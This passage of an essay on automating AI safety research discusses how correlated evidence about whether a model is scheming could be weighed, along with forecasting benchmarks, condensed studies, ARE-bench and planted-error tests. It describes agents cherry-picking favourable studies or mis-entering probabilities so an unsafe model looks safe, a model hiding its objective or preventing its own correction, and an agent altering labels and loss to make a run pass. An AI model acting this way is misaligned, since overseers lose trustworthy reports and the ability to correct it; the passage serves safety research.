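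The objection is still reasonable for the early models in the chain. Errors about today's models often surface in use, and researchers can correct them without serious harm. If capabilities rise gradually, many faulty methods may fail on a model that people can still retrain. The objection is weakest for the first model that can prevent its own correction, because researchers will not have tested the methods on such a model before.

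### A few decisive results

A company could avoid combining hundreds of papers if a single experiment settled whether the model was scheming. Bowkis and colleagues accept that fewer pieces of evidence are easier to combine. But that experiment could also rest on a doubtful assumption. Suppose one study were as strong as all ten in the example combined, so that a favourable result was 1,024 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If there were a 10% chance that its central assumption was false, it would also leave a 9% risk. However, people would have only one study to examine, and might find the assumption.

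Nobody has such an experiment, so a company might ask an agent to select the most important papers from a large collection. The company would then have to trust the agent's selection instead of working out how to combine the papers. If a model were unsafe, 25 independent studies like the one in the example would still produce ten favourable results on average. An agent that selected only those ten would make the model look very safe.

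One commenter hopes that AI systems will go beyond testing one model after another and build a complete theory of alignment, including the new concepts it needs. Such a theory might replace many weak findings with a few strong ones. People would still have to judge whether its concepts matched what they meant by safety, just as experts had to vet the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

### AI systems that weigh the evidence

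Perhaps AI systems could work out the correlations themselves. Safety engineers have proposed doing this with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams in which arrows show how the probability of one claim depends on another. For the ten studies, the network would have one node for the shared assumption, with an arrow to each study, and would give the correct 9%. But somebody has to notice the assumption to include it in the network, and choose the 10%. An agent that entered 1% instead would report a risk of 1.1%.

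Forecasting studies give some indication of how well AI systems weigh uncertain evidence. According to *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), forecasting agents often list their findings, discuss them in prose and then attach a probability without any explicit calculation. The paper proposes that the agent first derive a base probability from a quantitative model, then adjust it for each relevant factor, so that a reader can check every step. *WorldReasoner* (2026) tested agents on 345 questions with known outcomes and allowed them only evidence available before a set date. Agents made more accurate forecasts when they could retrieve this evidence, but still struggled to convert it into calibrated probabilities.

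Training can improve this skill. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and it beat four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, at forecasting from evidence. Training also reduced its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

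The reward in that experiment was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. This score only weakly penalises the error in the example. If the true risk is 9.2%, a forecaster who says 9.2% has an average penalty of 0.083, and one who says 0.1% averages 0.091. Developers would need a large number of similar questions to train that overconfidence away.

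They would also need to know the outcomes. A market question resolves on a fixed date, but a model that hides its objective for a long time may have the same record as a safe one. By the time the difference is visible, it may be too late to use the answer for training. Market questions could serve as a training proxy if the skill learned on them carries over to safety assessments, but researchers would have to show that it does.

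Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which agents predict sets of correlated events. For example, an agent might forecast flooding in ten neighbouring towns, and researchers would check whether it gave a realistic probability that all ten would flood together. The forecasting studies above mainly score one question at a time, so an agent could do well on them without being able to estimate how likely events are to happen together.

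### Condensing a body of research

One proposed remedy, which Bowkis and colleagues call compactification, is to reduce the amount of research people have to judge. An agent periodically carries out a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions earn a higher score, which developers could train the first agent to raise.

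In the invented project, the condensed study might ask each chat model the same questions ten times, before and after training. A reader could then predict that the models gave fewer false answers after training, but also fewer correct ones, and that much of the change came from answering less often. People could check that one experiment much more thoroughly than a hundred write-ups.

The score measures faithfulness to the original research, though, not truth. If a hundred papers share a false assumption, a condensed study that shares it will predict their conclusions very well. The method helps only if people who overlooked the assumption in a hundred papers examine it when they see it in three studies. A company should probably give some of the time it saves to researchers who would start from a different theory.

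The reply about trust describes a simpler aid that its author has tried, an interface for reviewing agent research. For each piece of research, it shows the hypothesis and a script that repeats the work with one click. It also shows any datasets or assumptions that several projects share, so if three projects use the same faulty dataset, a reader can see at once that all three are in doubt. The author hasn't yet found a version useful enough to replace their usual way of working.

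Another commenter, who works on verifying physical systems, suggests measuring how many of the relevant situations the tests have covered, which would replace part of one vague judgement with a count. The commenter concedes that this doesn't address correlated evidence and that nobody can prove the list of situations is complete.

### Replaying projects and planting errors

Researchers can test these methods only where they know the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest sandwiching experiments for this. For example, non-experts might receive ten papers that a specialist would recognise as all depending on one unreliable measurement. Researchers could compare how well different protocols help the non-experts notice the connection and adjust their confidence.

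They also suggest replaying completed projects. Researchers would give an agent the notes, code and intermediate documents from partway through a project, have it continue the work, and compare its performance with that of people. The closest test so far is *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren et al., 2026), which has 75 tasks built from researchers' real sessions with AI agents. In each task, the agent received one request, a summary of earlier decisions and the project's files as they were at that point in the session, including outdated drafts and failed attempts.

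GPT-6.1-Sol, the best of seven models, met every requirement on 66.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 56.9%, and the other five on at most 40.0%. Three of those five passed about 69% of the tasks when Lin and colleagues checked only the requested output and general standards. When the checks also covered earlier decisions and the contents of the project's files, those three passed between 28.4% and 40.0%.

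In one task, agents had to repair a training run that had stopped working. Two attempts got it running again, but one changed the labels and the loss, so it no longer followed the project's intended method. Errors like this are dangerous in a safety assessment because a reader may combine two results, thinking they measured the same thing.

ARE-bench tests single steps and compares models with one another rather than with people. It can therefore show that agents lose track of a project's commitments, but it can't show whether they would reach the project's conclusions or whether people given the same files would do better.

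Other tests would measure how well reviewers catch errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar plan to give safety researchers faulty AI outputs without warning and see whether they notice. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form and is no longer seriously working on it.

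A company's assessment could use planted errors to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers find 30 of 40 planted errors and also find 60 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found three quarters of them, and about 20 remain. But training for approval has already removed many of the real errors that reviewers would notice. The real errors left after training are probably harder to find than planted ones, so 20 would be an underestimate.

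Since Bowkis and colleagues made these proposals, nobody appears to have published a test of a complete safety assessment on a case with a known answer. Chen and colleagues' trial with Claude Sonnet 5 and an unfinished Opus 4.8 comes closest to a link in the successor chain, but Sonnet didn't have to decide whether the resulting model was safe to release. Chen and colleagues chose problems with benchmarks partly because these are safer to automate than the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.
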